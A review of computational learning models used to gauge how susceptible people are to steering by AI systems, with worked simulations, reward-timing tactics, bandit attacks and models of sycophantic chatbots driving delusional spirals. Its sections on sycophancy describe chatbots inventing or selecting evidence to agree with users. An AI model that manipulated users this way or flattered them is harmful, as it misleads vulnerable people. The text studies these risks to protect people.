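# Computational models of human learning as tools for predicting susceptibility to AI influence

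## How human learning is modelled and what counts as steering

Computational models of human learning are sets of equations, or small neural networks, that use a person's past choices and experiences to estimate the probability of what they will do next. Psychologists and neuroscientists use them to study how people learn from outcomes, advice and evidence. An AI system that recommends products, ranks posts or answers questions controls part of what its users see and can record how each of them responds. With a good model of how a user learns, it could in principle work out which sequence of outcomes or statements would lead that user to a chosen product or opinion. Researchers could use the same calculation to find the people and situations most in need of protection. Whether the calculation works depends on how accurate the models are and whether a model that predicts a person's behaviour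 well also shows how to influence it.

### Learning from payoffs

Many of these models come from a laboratory task called the two-armed bandit. A participant repeatedly chooses between two options, much like two slot machines, and after each choice receives either a reward, such as a point or a cent, or nothing. On social media, the reward can be a like. The options differ in how often they give a reward, and the participant has to learn this by trying them.

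In a primer for beginners, Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, build the standard model from two parts. The first is a learning rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. The learner holds an expectation Q for each option and, after choosing an option, revises its Q:

Q ← Q + α(payoff − Q)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, the payoff received minus the payoff expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the person adds to the expectation. For a learner with Q = 0.5 and α = 0.2, a payoff of 1 raises the expectation to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the next choice of the same option gives a payoff of 0, the expectation drops to 0.48. Researchers call this family of models Q-learning.

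The second part, the softmax rule, turns expectations into choices. For two options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

Here β is choice sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in expected payoff affects choice. If the expected payoffs of two options are 0.6 and 0.4, a person with β = 5 picks the better option 73% of the time, and a person with β = 1 only 55% of the time. At β = 0, they pick each option half the time. Someone with a very low β is hard to steer through payoffs, because even a large shift in their expectations barely changes their choices.

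Researchers fit the model by searching for the values of α and β that make the person's recorded choices most probable. The result is a learner model, meaning any fitted model that predicts a person's next choice from past choices and outcomes.

The learning rule assumes that revisions are proportional to the prediction error, which may be too simple. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) had 632 people in two studies watch phones come off an imaginary assembly line and estimate, after each one, how likely the next was to work. An algorithm then searched a library of candidate terms for the equation that best described how the estimates changed. For the first study, it found that the change in the expectation Q was 0.11 × outcome − 0.24 × Q², where the outcome is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a broken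 one. Under this equation, an expectation stops rising at about 0.68 even if every phone works, because the two terms cancel at that point. The equation explained 20% of the variation in people's revisions in the first study, against 14% for the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and 20% against 17% in the second, so most of the variation remained unexplained in both. Models that incorporated the equation predicted choices better than classical models in eight of nine published datasets.

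### Habit and unequal learning rates

People repeat their earlier choices more often than the basic model predicts. One explanation is perseveration, a tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome. Modellers represent it with a trace C for each option, which moves toward 1 when the person chooses that option and toward 0 when they do not. The softmax rule then combines the difference in traces with the difference in expectations, so a person can keep choosing an option that no longer brings rewards.

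The other explanation is that people learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes. If α is 0.3 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.1 for worse-than-expected ones, and an option pays out half the time, upward and downward revisions balance at an average expectation of 0.75. The learner therefore comes to expect a payoff three times in four. Learning more from good outcomes in this way is called positivity bias. When people also see what the option they passed over would have paid, the pattern can turn into confirmation bias, in which they learn more from a good outcome on their own choice and from a bad outcome on the alternative. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* points out that the bias can widen the perceived gap between a good option and a worse one, which helps people whose choices are noisy.

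The two explanations have been difficult to separate. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, fitted a combined model to new data from a web experiment, with 143 people in each version of the task. The unequal learning rates disappeared once the model allowed for gradual perseveration, but they remained in one of two older datasets that had seemed to show them. A larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), covered nine experiments with 363 people and found that allowing for perseveration reduced the bias without removing it.

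Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, then showed that the combined model is unreliable. They simulated participants who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat their choices. When they fitted the combined model to these choices, they found a confirmation bias in nearly every experimental design, although the simulated participants had none. Even with a more careful fitting method, the false bias persisted until a simulated participant had made around 7,000 choices, while real experiments usually collect 200 to 400. A stricter test that corrects for this artefact found a significant difference between the two learning rates in five of ten published experiments and in the pooled data from all ten.

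The bias therefore appears real on average, with a difference of roughly 0.1 between the two rates, but an estimate for one person from a few hundred choices is not very reliable. If habit drives the repetition, someone trying to steer that person only has to get them to choose the target a few times, by any means, but if unequal learning drives it, those early choices must also be rewarded.

### Updating beliefs

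Payoffs are only one channel of influence. A chatbot mostly works through statements, and there the matching model is Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a person thinks a claim has a 25% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 3, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 3 × 1/3 = 1, or a 50% chance. When the evidence is advice, the ratio depends on the adviser. If an assistant agrees with its user whether or not the user is right, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a Bayesian who knew this would not change their estimate.

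People depart from Bayes' rule, and modellers often represent this by raising the likelihood ratio to a power c, which is below 1 when a person infers too little from the evidence and above 1 when they infer too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that both errors occur, depending on how strong the evidence is. They showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. When the card's suit had a 1/2 to 3/5 chance of pointing to the right deck, people revised their beliefs too much, and for very weak signals they acted as if the card were twice as informative as it was. They revised too little when the chance was 2/3 or higher, and made no consistent error between 3/5 and 2/3. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chances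 of winning during a hypothetical game showed the same pattern, overreacting to baskets in the first quarter and underreacting in the fourth.

Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people usually know which direction a piece of news should shift their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they settle on an intermediate amount. If the same happens in conversation, a series of weak hints could shift a person's beliefs too far, while one decisive fact would shift them too little. The experiments do not establish this for persuasion, since nobody was choosing the cards in order to persuade. The theory also assumes that people pay attention to the signal and that its direction is clear, which may not be true in an argument with a chatbot.

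### Fitting a network instead of an equation

A hand-written equation can capture only the patterns its author thought to include. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) asked 101 people, of whom 34 had unipolar depression and 33 bipolar disorder, to press a left or a right button for snacks. Immediately after a reward, healthy participants and those with unipolar depression became less likely to press the same button again. Q-learning models, with or without perseveration, predicted the opposite, because in them a reward always makes the rewarded option more attractive. Someone relying on these models to steer such a participant would have used a snack to keep them pressing one button, but the snack would have made them more likely to switch on the next press.

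Dezfouli and colleagues instead used a recurrent neural network. Such a network stores a set of numbers, updates them after every trial using the last choice and its payoff, and converts them into probabilities for the next choice. The researchers trained the network by adjusting its connections until these probabilities fit people's choices. They then froze the connections and had the network do the task as a simulated participant. It reproduced the switch after a payoff, although no one had written a rule for it.

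Large networks are hard to interpret and need a lot of data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) addressed both problems in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They compared very small networks with classical models that track the same number of changing quantities, such as one expected value per option. In three human tasks, each with 918 to 1,961 participants, networks of two to four units predicted behaviour better than every classical model of equal size, and networks of five to twenty units predicted it best. Some of the gains were small. A network trained on a single subject needed 500 to 3,000 trials to overtake the classical models, far more than most human experiments provide. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on data from all subjects, then used it to train a small one for each individual. In one mouse example, this reduced the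 trials needed from 3,000 to 350. The method gives an advantage to anyone who holds records on many people, because those records compensate for having little data on each individual.

### Measuring steering and susceptibility

Steering means arranging what a person sees or receives so as to move their choices or beliefs toward a set target. A payoff schedule, the plan that fixes when and on which option payoffs are placed, can steer, and so can a chatbot's selection of arguments. The definition leaves open whether the target is good for the person. Susceptibility is how far a given steering attempt moves a person, compared with a stated baseline without it:

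susceptibility = P(target, with steering) − P(target, baseline)

For beliefs, researchers measure steering by the change in the probability a person states, instead of by choice probability. The baseline is usually a comparable group that did not receive the steering attempt.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a simple case of steering. A learner makes 100 choices between two options. The designer must assign exactly 25 payoffs to each option and wants the learner to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. A learner choosing at random would pick the target 50% of the time. A simulated Q-learner picked it 64% of the time under a schedule that Dan and Loewenstein had optimised for Q-learning, so its susceptibility to that schedule was 14 percentage points. It picked the target 55% of the time under a common-sense schedule, with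 all the target's payoffs at the start and all the other option's at the end, and 53% of the time under a schedule optimised for a different model of learning. Because susceptibility depends on the schedule, a figure means little unless the steering attempt is reported with it. The baseline matters just as much. A real person who would have chosen the target 60% of the time without steering, and chooses it 64% of the time with steering, has moved by four points.

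These schedules were open-loop, meaning they were fixed before the session began. Closed-loop steering adapts to the person's choices during the session, which is closer to what a recommender system or chatbot can do.

Susceptibility may not be a trait that a person carries from one situation to the next. In these models, which of two learners is more susceptible can depend on the schedule of payoffs and on when they are compared. Suppose two learners both start with an expectation of 0.5, one with α = 0.5 and the other with α = 0.1. After a single payoff, the fast learner expects 0.75 and the slow one 0.55, so the fast learner looks easier to win over. After two further choices of the same option that pay nothing, the fast learner's expectation falls to 0.19 and the slow one's to 0.45. Similarly, in the card experiments, the strength of the signal determined whether people on average moved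 too far or not far enough. People also differed from one another, and the pattern was stronger among those with less experience of the task. But to show that susceptibility is a trait, researchers have to measure the same people under more than one steering attempt and find that their ranking holds, because a difference between conditions can be large and reliable even if no such ranking exists.

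Predicting ordinary choices also differs from predicting choices under attempted steering. Researchers usually fit a learner model to histories that arise when nobody is trying to steer the person. A steerer deliberately produces unusual histories, and two models that agree on ordinary histories can make different predictions for these. For example, in simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, confirmation bias and perseveration both produced a lasting preference between two equally good options, and both slowed the switch when the better option became the worse one. But when offered a safe option and a risky one with the same average payoff, simulated learners with a strong confirmation bias leaned toward the risky option, while perseverative ones leaned away from it. Dan and Loewenstein propose judging models by how well schedules built on them shape behaviour, rather than by how closely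 the models fit past choices, and experiments that do this with people are a stricter check.

### Human judgements as training data

Human choices also enter AI systems earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is usually modelled as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), which is the softmax rule again with scores in place of expected payoffs. The developers then adjust the language model's policy, its distribution over possible responses, so that its responses score well. This procedure does not separate raters' good judgement from their weaknesses. If raters lean toward answers that agree with them, the reward model will tend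 to score agreement highly, and training can push the policy toward sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The same bias can then affect how a user who shares it responds to the answers, even if no one has fitted a learner model to that user or picked an opinion for them to hold.

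## What simulations of learning from payoffs predict

The learning rule and the softmax rule together are enough to calculate how far a run of payoffs shifts a simulated learner's choices. The result depends on the learner's learning rate α, its choice sensitivity β, and whether it weights good and bad outcomes equally. Over a longer run, this weighting matters more than the learning rate.

### A worked example

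Suppose a simulated learner chooses repeatedly between a target and an alternative. Its choice sensitivity is β = 5. It expects nothing from either option at first (Q = 0), so it picks each half the time. Then the target pays 1 on three choices running. Each payoff closes a fraction α of the remaining distance between the learner's expectation and 1, so after three payoffs

Q = 1 − (1 − α)³

With α = 0.3, this comes to 0.657, and the learner now chooses the target 96% of the time. With α = 0.1, it comes to 0.271, and the learner chooses the target 79% of the time.

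The payoffs then stop, and each learner chooses the target five more times. Each unpaid choice reduces the learner's remaining expectation by a fraction α. The fast learner's expectation falls below the slow learner's on the fourth unpaid choice. After the fifth, it is 0.110 for the fast learner and 0.160 for the slow learner.

A learner with a positivity bias (learning rate α = 0.3 for gains and 0.1 for disappointments) comes to choose the target as quickly as the fast learner but moves away from it much more slowly. The table gives the probability that each learner chooses the target next.

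| Simulated learner | After three payoffs | After five more target choices, all unpaid | After twenty, all unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (α = 0.3) | 96% | 63% | 50% |
| Slow (α = 0.1) | 79% | 69% | 54% |
| Positivity bias (0.3 for gains, 0.1 for disappointments) | 96% | 87% | 60% |

A learner is easier to steer when its learning rate for gains is high, and the effect lasts longer when its rate for disappointments is low. A learner biased toward gains can therefore be both easy to steer and slow to recover, whereas a learner with a single rate can be only one of these.

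The same holds in the long run. If a learner keeps choosing an option that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, upward and downward revisions balance at an average expectation of

Q* = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

where α₊ is the rate for gains and α₋ the rate for disappointments. Doubling both rates leaves Q* unchanged, so learning speed drops out and only the ratio between the rates remains. With a ratio of three to one, an option that pays a quarter of the time produces an average expectation of 0.5. An unbiased learner would need payoffs on half of its choices to expect as much. The models therefore predict that positivity bias matters more than learning speed, except where the steerer needs just one choice right after the payoffs.

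The results also depend on the learner's starting expectations. If the learner begins with Q = 0.5 for both options, the five unrewarded choices count heavily against the target, because the alternative stays at 0.5. The fast learner then picks the target only 14% of the time, the slow one 35% and the biased one 49%. The order is the same, but all three are below their starting 50%, so the attempt has backfired.

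### Whether people learn this way

*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* reports that estimated learning rates show the same asymmetry across tasks and species. Much of the human evidence comes from experiments on simple choices between symbols. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues ran two of these for *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017). In each, 20 people made 192 choices to win points or avoid losing them. One group saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and learned more from wins than from losses. The other group also saw the outcome of the option they rejected, and showed a confirmation bias. The model that best described this second group had one learning rate for outcomes that supported the choice and another for outcomes that counted against it.

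Participants with a stronger bias behaved more as the worked example predicts. In one condition, one option won 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these rates swapped after 12 trials. The more biased participants were slower to switch to the newly better option, and bias correlated with later accuracy at −0.66 and −0.47 in the two groups. They also settled more firmly on one option when two were equally good.

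Simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that habit could explain both patterns. Palminteri and colleagues had tested and rejected a habit model, but their model counted only the most recent choice. When Sugawara and Katahira refitted the data with a model in which habit builds up over several choices, the bias disappeared in the first group and shrank in the second.

The worked example can be extended to a habitual learner with α = 0.3 for all outcomes and a choice trace that moves 30% of the way toward 1 each time it picks the target. The trace has a weight of 1.5 in the softmax rule, as in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations. After three payoffs and five choices without a payoff, this learner picks the target 88% of the time and the learner with a positivity bias picks it 87% of the time, which makes the two hard to tell apart. They diverge only if the choices without a payoff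 continue. After twenty, the habitual learner still picks the target 82% of the time, while the biased one picks it 60% of the time. If the target never pays off, the habitual learner picks it 80% of the time after eight choices of it, while the biased one stays at 50%.

In the stricter test by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, only three of the ten experiments showed a significant bias both in the difference between the two learning rates and in that difference relative to their sum. The second experiment by Palminteri and colleagues was one of the three, but their first showed no significant bias on either measure.

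Some people may even have the opposite bias, learning more from disappointments than from gains. Participants showed this pattern in the older dataset where Sugawara and Katahira still found unequal rates, which came from a task with safe and risky options. If the rates in the worked example were swapped, such a learner would fall from 79% after the three payoffs to 56% after the five unpaid choices. A steerer who assumed a positivity bias would badly overestimate how long the effect lasts.

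A positivity bias can also be useful, which may be why it is common. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, let populations of 1,000 simulated learners evolve for 200 generations. In each generation, the least accurate 5% left no copies and the most accurate 5% left two. When payoff rates stayed fixed, a positivity bias evolved in every run of all settings but one. In that setting, the richest, the options paid 45% and 95% of the time, and the opposite bias evolved in 64% of runs. Disappointments are rare there, so they carry more information. A habit of repeating choices evolved less reliably, mostly in easy, rich or long tasks.

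*Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* adds that the bias helps less when payoffs change over time. A steerer who gives generous payoffs at first and then stops creates such a change, and so exploits a way of learning that works well when payoffs are stable.

### Choice sensitivity

At β = 1, the three payoffs of the worked example bring even the fast learner to the target only 66% of the time, instead of 96%. There is also a ceiling. When payoffs are either 0 or 1, the expectations of two options can differ by at most 1, so the highest possible probability of choosing the target is

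P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

which is 99% for β = 5 but only 73% for β = 1. No payoff schedule can push a learner without habits past that point.

This protection reduces the learner's payoffs. Suppose one option gives a payoff 75% of the time, the other 25%, and the learner's expectations match those rates. With β = 5, it picks the better option 92% of the time and collects about 71 payoffs in 100 choices. With β = 1, it picks the better option 62% of the time and collects about 56, compared with 50 for choosing at random. The learner with β = 1 resists steering because it makes little use of anything it has learned, including what is true. Low susceptibility in a payoff task is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

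### Hidden outcomes, short sessions and timing

In many tasks, people see only the outcome of the option they chose, so the learning rule updates only that option's expectation. Someone steering their choices can therefore limit the effect of a payoff by placing it on an option they are unlikely to choose. In the problem posed by Dan and Loewenstein, for example, the designer must give the alternative as many payoffs as the target. But if the learner is choosing the target 96% of the time, a payoff placed on the alternative has only a 4% chance of being seen.

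A steerer who can watch the learner's choices can exploit this better than one who must fix the schedule in advance. Dan and Loewenstein trained a neural network to place each payoff based on the learner's choices and payoffs so far. Their simulated Q-learner then picked the target 70% of the time, compared with 64% under their best fixed schedule. But when they optimised the reactive schedule for a different model of learning, the Q-learner picked the target only 52% of the time, barely above chance.

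When a learner sees the outcomes of both options, rewards from the option it didn't choose are no longer hidden. Suppose that, in the worked example, the alternative would also have paid on the first three choices. A learner with α = 0.3 that cannot see this chooses the target 96% of the time. If it sees both outcomes and learns equally from them, both expectations rise to 0.657 and it chooses the target 50% of the time. Confirmation bias undoes most of this protection. If the learner instead applies α = 0.1 when the unchosen option pays more than expected, its expectation for the alternative rises only to 0.271, and it still chooses the target 87% of the time.

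Some evidence from humans suggests that seeing the outcomes of both options helps. In a study by Palminteri and colleagues, participants who saw both outcomes chose the better option more often than those who saw only one, although the two groups were small and the difference was barely significant. Palminteri and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which full feedback made choices worse because one option had rare good outcomes. A disclosure rule that works against one payoff schedule might therefore fail against another.

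Short sessions favour the steerer because the learner has less time to find out what the alternative offers. If the target yields payoffs often enough to keep the fast learner's expectation of it at 0.657, the learner tries the alternative about once in 28 choices. The chance that it never tries the alternative is 48% over 20 choices and under 3% over 100. One payoff from the alternative lowers the target's share of choices from 96% to 86%.

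More time does not always correct a preference, though. Participants in *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* first acquired a preference for the option that appeared more often. Most groups still preferred it after they had been free to explore, even when exploring carried no penalty.

Controlling when the payoffs come also helps. If the three payoffs come at the end of the eight target choices instead of the beginning, the fast learner finishes at 96% instead of 63%. The slow learner gains only 10 points and the biased one 9. Someone who needs a single choice at a known moment, such as a purchase, would do best to place the payoffs just before it. But to get many choices over a long period, they have to give some payoffs early, because otherwise the learner has no reason to keep picking the target.

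A steerer can also choose which part of a payoff comes first. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, 87 people in one study and 90 in another chose between options that gave part of their payoff at once and part later. In the first study, people picked the better option 88% of the time when most of its payoff came at once, but 53% of the time when most came later. The figures in the second study were 77% and 62%. The bias toward immediate payoffs grew over the course of the experiment.

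### Attacks on bandit algorithms

Someone who can set payoffs without limit can steer a learner almost completely, at least when the learner is software. Companies use bandit algorithms to learn by trial and error which article or advertisement to show. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice such an algorithm makes and its true payoff, and can change the payoff before the algorithm receives it.

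In one attack, the attacker leaves the payoffs of the target, the option it wants the algorithm to choose, unchanged. Whenever the algorithm picks another option, the attacker lowers that payoff just enough to keep the option's average below the target's by a safety margin. The algorithm then returns to the target and the attacker rarely has to act again, so the total change to payoffs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the target's payoffs instead would require a change on almost every round. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with two options, the algorithm chose the worse one 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

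*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits (2023)* extends the result to every no-regret algorithm, one whose average shortfall against the best single option shrinks toward zero. An attacker can make any such algorithm choose the target option in nearly all rounds, while changing the payoffs by an average amount per round that also shrinks toward zero. These algorithms are vulnerable because they reliably find the option that appears to pay best, even when an attacker has made it appear so. A learner with low β is safer because it is less reliable at finding that option.

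These proofs show what is possible in an extreme case and do not carry over directly to people. Jun and colleagues let the attacker subtract any amount from a payoff, and they note that bounded or all-or-nothing payoffs would need a new analysis. An attacker who can only give or withhold a point has much less power, especially if they must place a fixed number of points on each option. The simulated attack also ran for far longer than the few hundred choices of a typical experiment. The algorithms Jun and colleagues attacked weigh all past payoffs equally, so an early bad result stays in the average permanently. For a person with α = 0.3, only 17% of that result's effect remains after they choose the same option five more times, though they may never go back to it.

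People may also learn in ways that the equations leave out. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning (2026)* challenges the assumption that a few running totals can both summarise past payoffs and drive the next choice. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, found that the biases also depend on how reliable the feedback is, so the learning rates that a steerer estimates from honest feedback may not hold once the person has reason to distrust the feedback.

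## What simulations of conversations with an agreeing chatbot predict

A chatbot can lead people to false beliefs simply by agreeing with whatever each user says, even when nobody has picked a target, as the steerers in the payoff simulations all do. Training on human ratings can encourage this tendency to agree. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how it might produce what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which a person becomes convinced of an outlandish idea over long conversations with a chatbot. They report that the Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases.

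### A model of delusional spirals

The simulated user is unsure which of two opposing claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. One of the claims is true, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random, in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 60% of rounds.
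2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true claim and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it replies sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of its two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
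4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

The number π measures how sycophantic the bot is. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate for leading chatbots.

The first simulated user is naive, and assumes that every report is true and picked at random. A report in favour of the false claim has a 3/5 chance of appearing if that claim holds and a 2/5 chance if it does not, so it multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. One such report takes an undecided user from 50% to 60%, and a second takes them to 69%. A report in favour of the truth divides the odds by 1.5, so the user's belief depends only on how many more reports favour the false claim than the truth. Being 99% sure requires odds of 99 to 1, which an undecided user reaches with a surplus of twelve reports, since eleven give odds of 86 to 1 and twelve give 130 to 1. Each confirmation also makes the user more likely to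 voice the same opinion in the next round, and a sycophantic bot will then confirm it again.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial bot (π = 0), this almost never happened, and its probability is below (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. At π = 1, it happened in half of all conversations, because the truth no longer affects what the bot reports and an undecided user is equally likely to end up convinced of either claim. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial bot. Solving the model's equations directly gives a rate of about 31% at π = 0.5. Relative to the impartial bot, a naive user's susceptibility at that level is about 30 percentage points.

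### Random errors and selected truths

A sycophantic bot that invents evidence is both inaccurate and agreeable. To separate the two, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot whose invented evidence was unrelated to the user's opinion. This bot also misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every level of π above zero. At π = 1, when all its reports are random, the equations give a rate of about 23%, compared with 50% for the sycophantic bot.

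Another simulation used a sycophantic bot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to report. Spirals became rarer, but they still increased with π. The bot usually has something suitable to report, because at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the false claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). At π = 1, the equations give a spiral rate of about 15%.

That figure depends on how much evidence the bot can choose from. With five pieces instead of two, it would have at least one fact that supports the false claim 92% of the time. Restricting a chatbot to accurate statements would therefore protect naive users less on subjects where the evidence is plentiful and mixed, such as the side effects of a common drug.

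### How "ideal" the users are

The naive user is ideal only in applying Bayes' rule without error. They are wrong about how the bot picks its reports, and every later step builds on that mistake. The result for this user shows that careful reasoning does not make up for misplaced trust, which few people would dispute.

An informed user knows how both an impartial and a sycophantic bot would choose a report, begins by treating every level of π as equally likely, and estimates π during the conversation. Spirals were much rarer for this user than for the naive user at every level, but still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upward because a bot that agrees nearly all the time is easy to detect. Restricting the bot to true facts made spirals more common for the informed user, probably because selected facts give fewer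 signs of sycophancy than invented ones.

Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, or 60% of all defendants. Half of those flagged are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

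The judge's beliefs are still correct on average, because 60% of defendants have a 50% chance of being guilty and the rest have no chance, which averages to 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees only this average. The prosecutor can change how often the judge's belief crosses the threshold for conviction by choosing what evidence the judge sees. A sycophantic bot can likewise change how often a user's belief crosses 99%. Unlike the prosecutor, it isn't aiming for a particular verdict, and it can hide what it finds.

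A judge who convicts at 50% will make many mistakes, however, whereas the model counts a spiral only when a user is 99% sure of the false claim. If an informed user's assumptions about the bot are correct, their chance of ever becoming that sure is at most 1 in 99. This is an average over the levels of π they thought equally likely, so the chance may be higher at some levels. The risk to a fully informed user in any one conversation is therefore small. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small risks matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

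Real users may know about sycophancy but not use that knowledge the way the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues cite two widely reported cases in which people came to suspect that their chatbot was sycophantic but continued to spiral.

### Growing confident without learning

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modelled a milder kind of agreement. In their simulation, a user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with an example drawn as if that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the example for fresh evidence about the world. Batista and Griffiths proved that the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change. If users initially give the right answer a 20% chance on average, they still do after the conversation. But each user becomes more certain of one hypothesis, which is often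 wrong.

The two models differ on whether agreement amplifies a person's initial leaning. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the chatbot's examples sometimes count against the user's hypothesis, because even a true hypothesis produces some unfavourable evidence. With two hypotheses and a long enough conversation, 60% of users who start 60% sure of a claim end up convinced of it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the sycophantic bot always picks the most favourable report. At π = 1, their equations imply that 74% of users who start at 60% end up convinced, as do 26% of those who start at 40%.

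Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Many people guess too narrow a rule in this kind of puzzle, such as numbers that go up by two. A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so people can't tell from it that their guess is wrong.

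Of the participants who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with no special instructions. The rate was 8.4% when the chatbot was told to confirm people's guesses, 14.1% when it was told to contradict them, and 11.8% when it was told to flatter participants. Confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 10 with the confirming one, but fell by 21 with the contradicting one and by 57 with random even numbers.

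The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one that deliberately confirmed guesses. But the 5-point rise in confidence was small, and the difference in discovery rates between the confirming and contradicting chatbots was not statistically significant. Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of people who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming chatbot. The clearest finding is that people learned most from examples chosen without regard to what they already thought.

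### Which people and conditions the models point to

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, whether a user ends up convinced of a false claim depends heavily on their starting belief. With a bot that always agrees, a naive user who initially gives the claim a 23% chance of being true ends up convinced in fewer than 3% of conversations, compared with 90% for one who starts at 69%. The people most at risk are those who already lean toward a false idea, and the model gives no reason to expect an agreeing chatbot to plant an idea that the user finds implausible.

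Trust in the chatbot affects how quickly a belief grows. A user who gives each report half its proper weight, by raising its likelihood ratio to the power 0.5, needs 23 net confirmations instead of 12 to pass 99%. A user who gives each report double weight needs six. In the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, people on average gave about the right weight to evidence of this strength.

The risk grows with the length of the conversation. With a bot that always agrees, an undecided user has a 9% chance of becoming 99% sure of the false claim within 12 rounds and about a 50% chance within 100. Evidence from other sources reduces the risk but does not remove it. If a naive user gets every second piece of evidence from an impartial source and trusts it as much as the bot, their position is close to that of someone using a bot with π = 0.5, and their risk drops from 50% to about 31%.

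*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that several of these conditions are more common among people with psychiatric illness. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In the paper's account, a chatbot validates a user's belief, the user expresses it more strongly, and the chatbot adapts its replies to the stronger version. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, much like the simulated user who gives each report double weight. Lonely people can end up having longer conversations with a chatbot, and they have fewer people around them to question a belief. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it will not reject them, and so miss chances to test their ideas on other people.

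Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about being left out of a team lunch to illustrate the loop. One copy of the language model GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. A one-point increase in the chatbot's paranoia predicted a 0.37-point increase in the user's next message, and a one-point increase in the user's paranoia predicted a 0.45-point increase in the chatbot's. These figures are weak evidence of how patients would react, because a language model played the user and some of the chatbots were told to encourage paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their account speculative.

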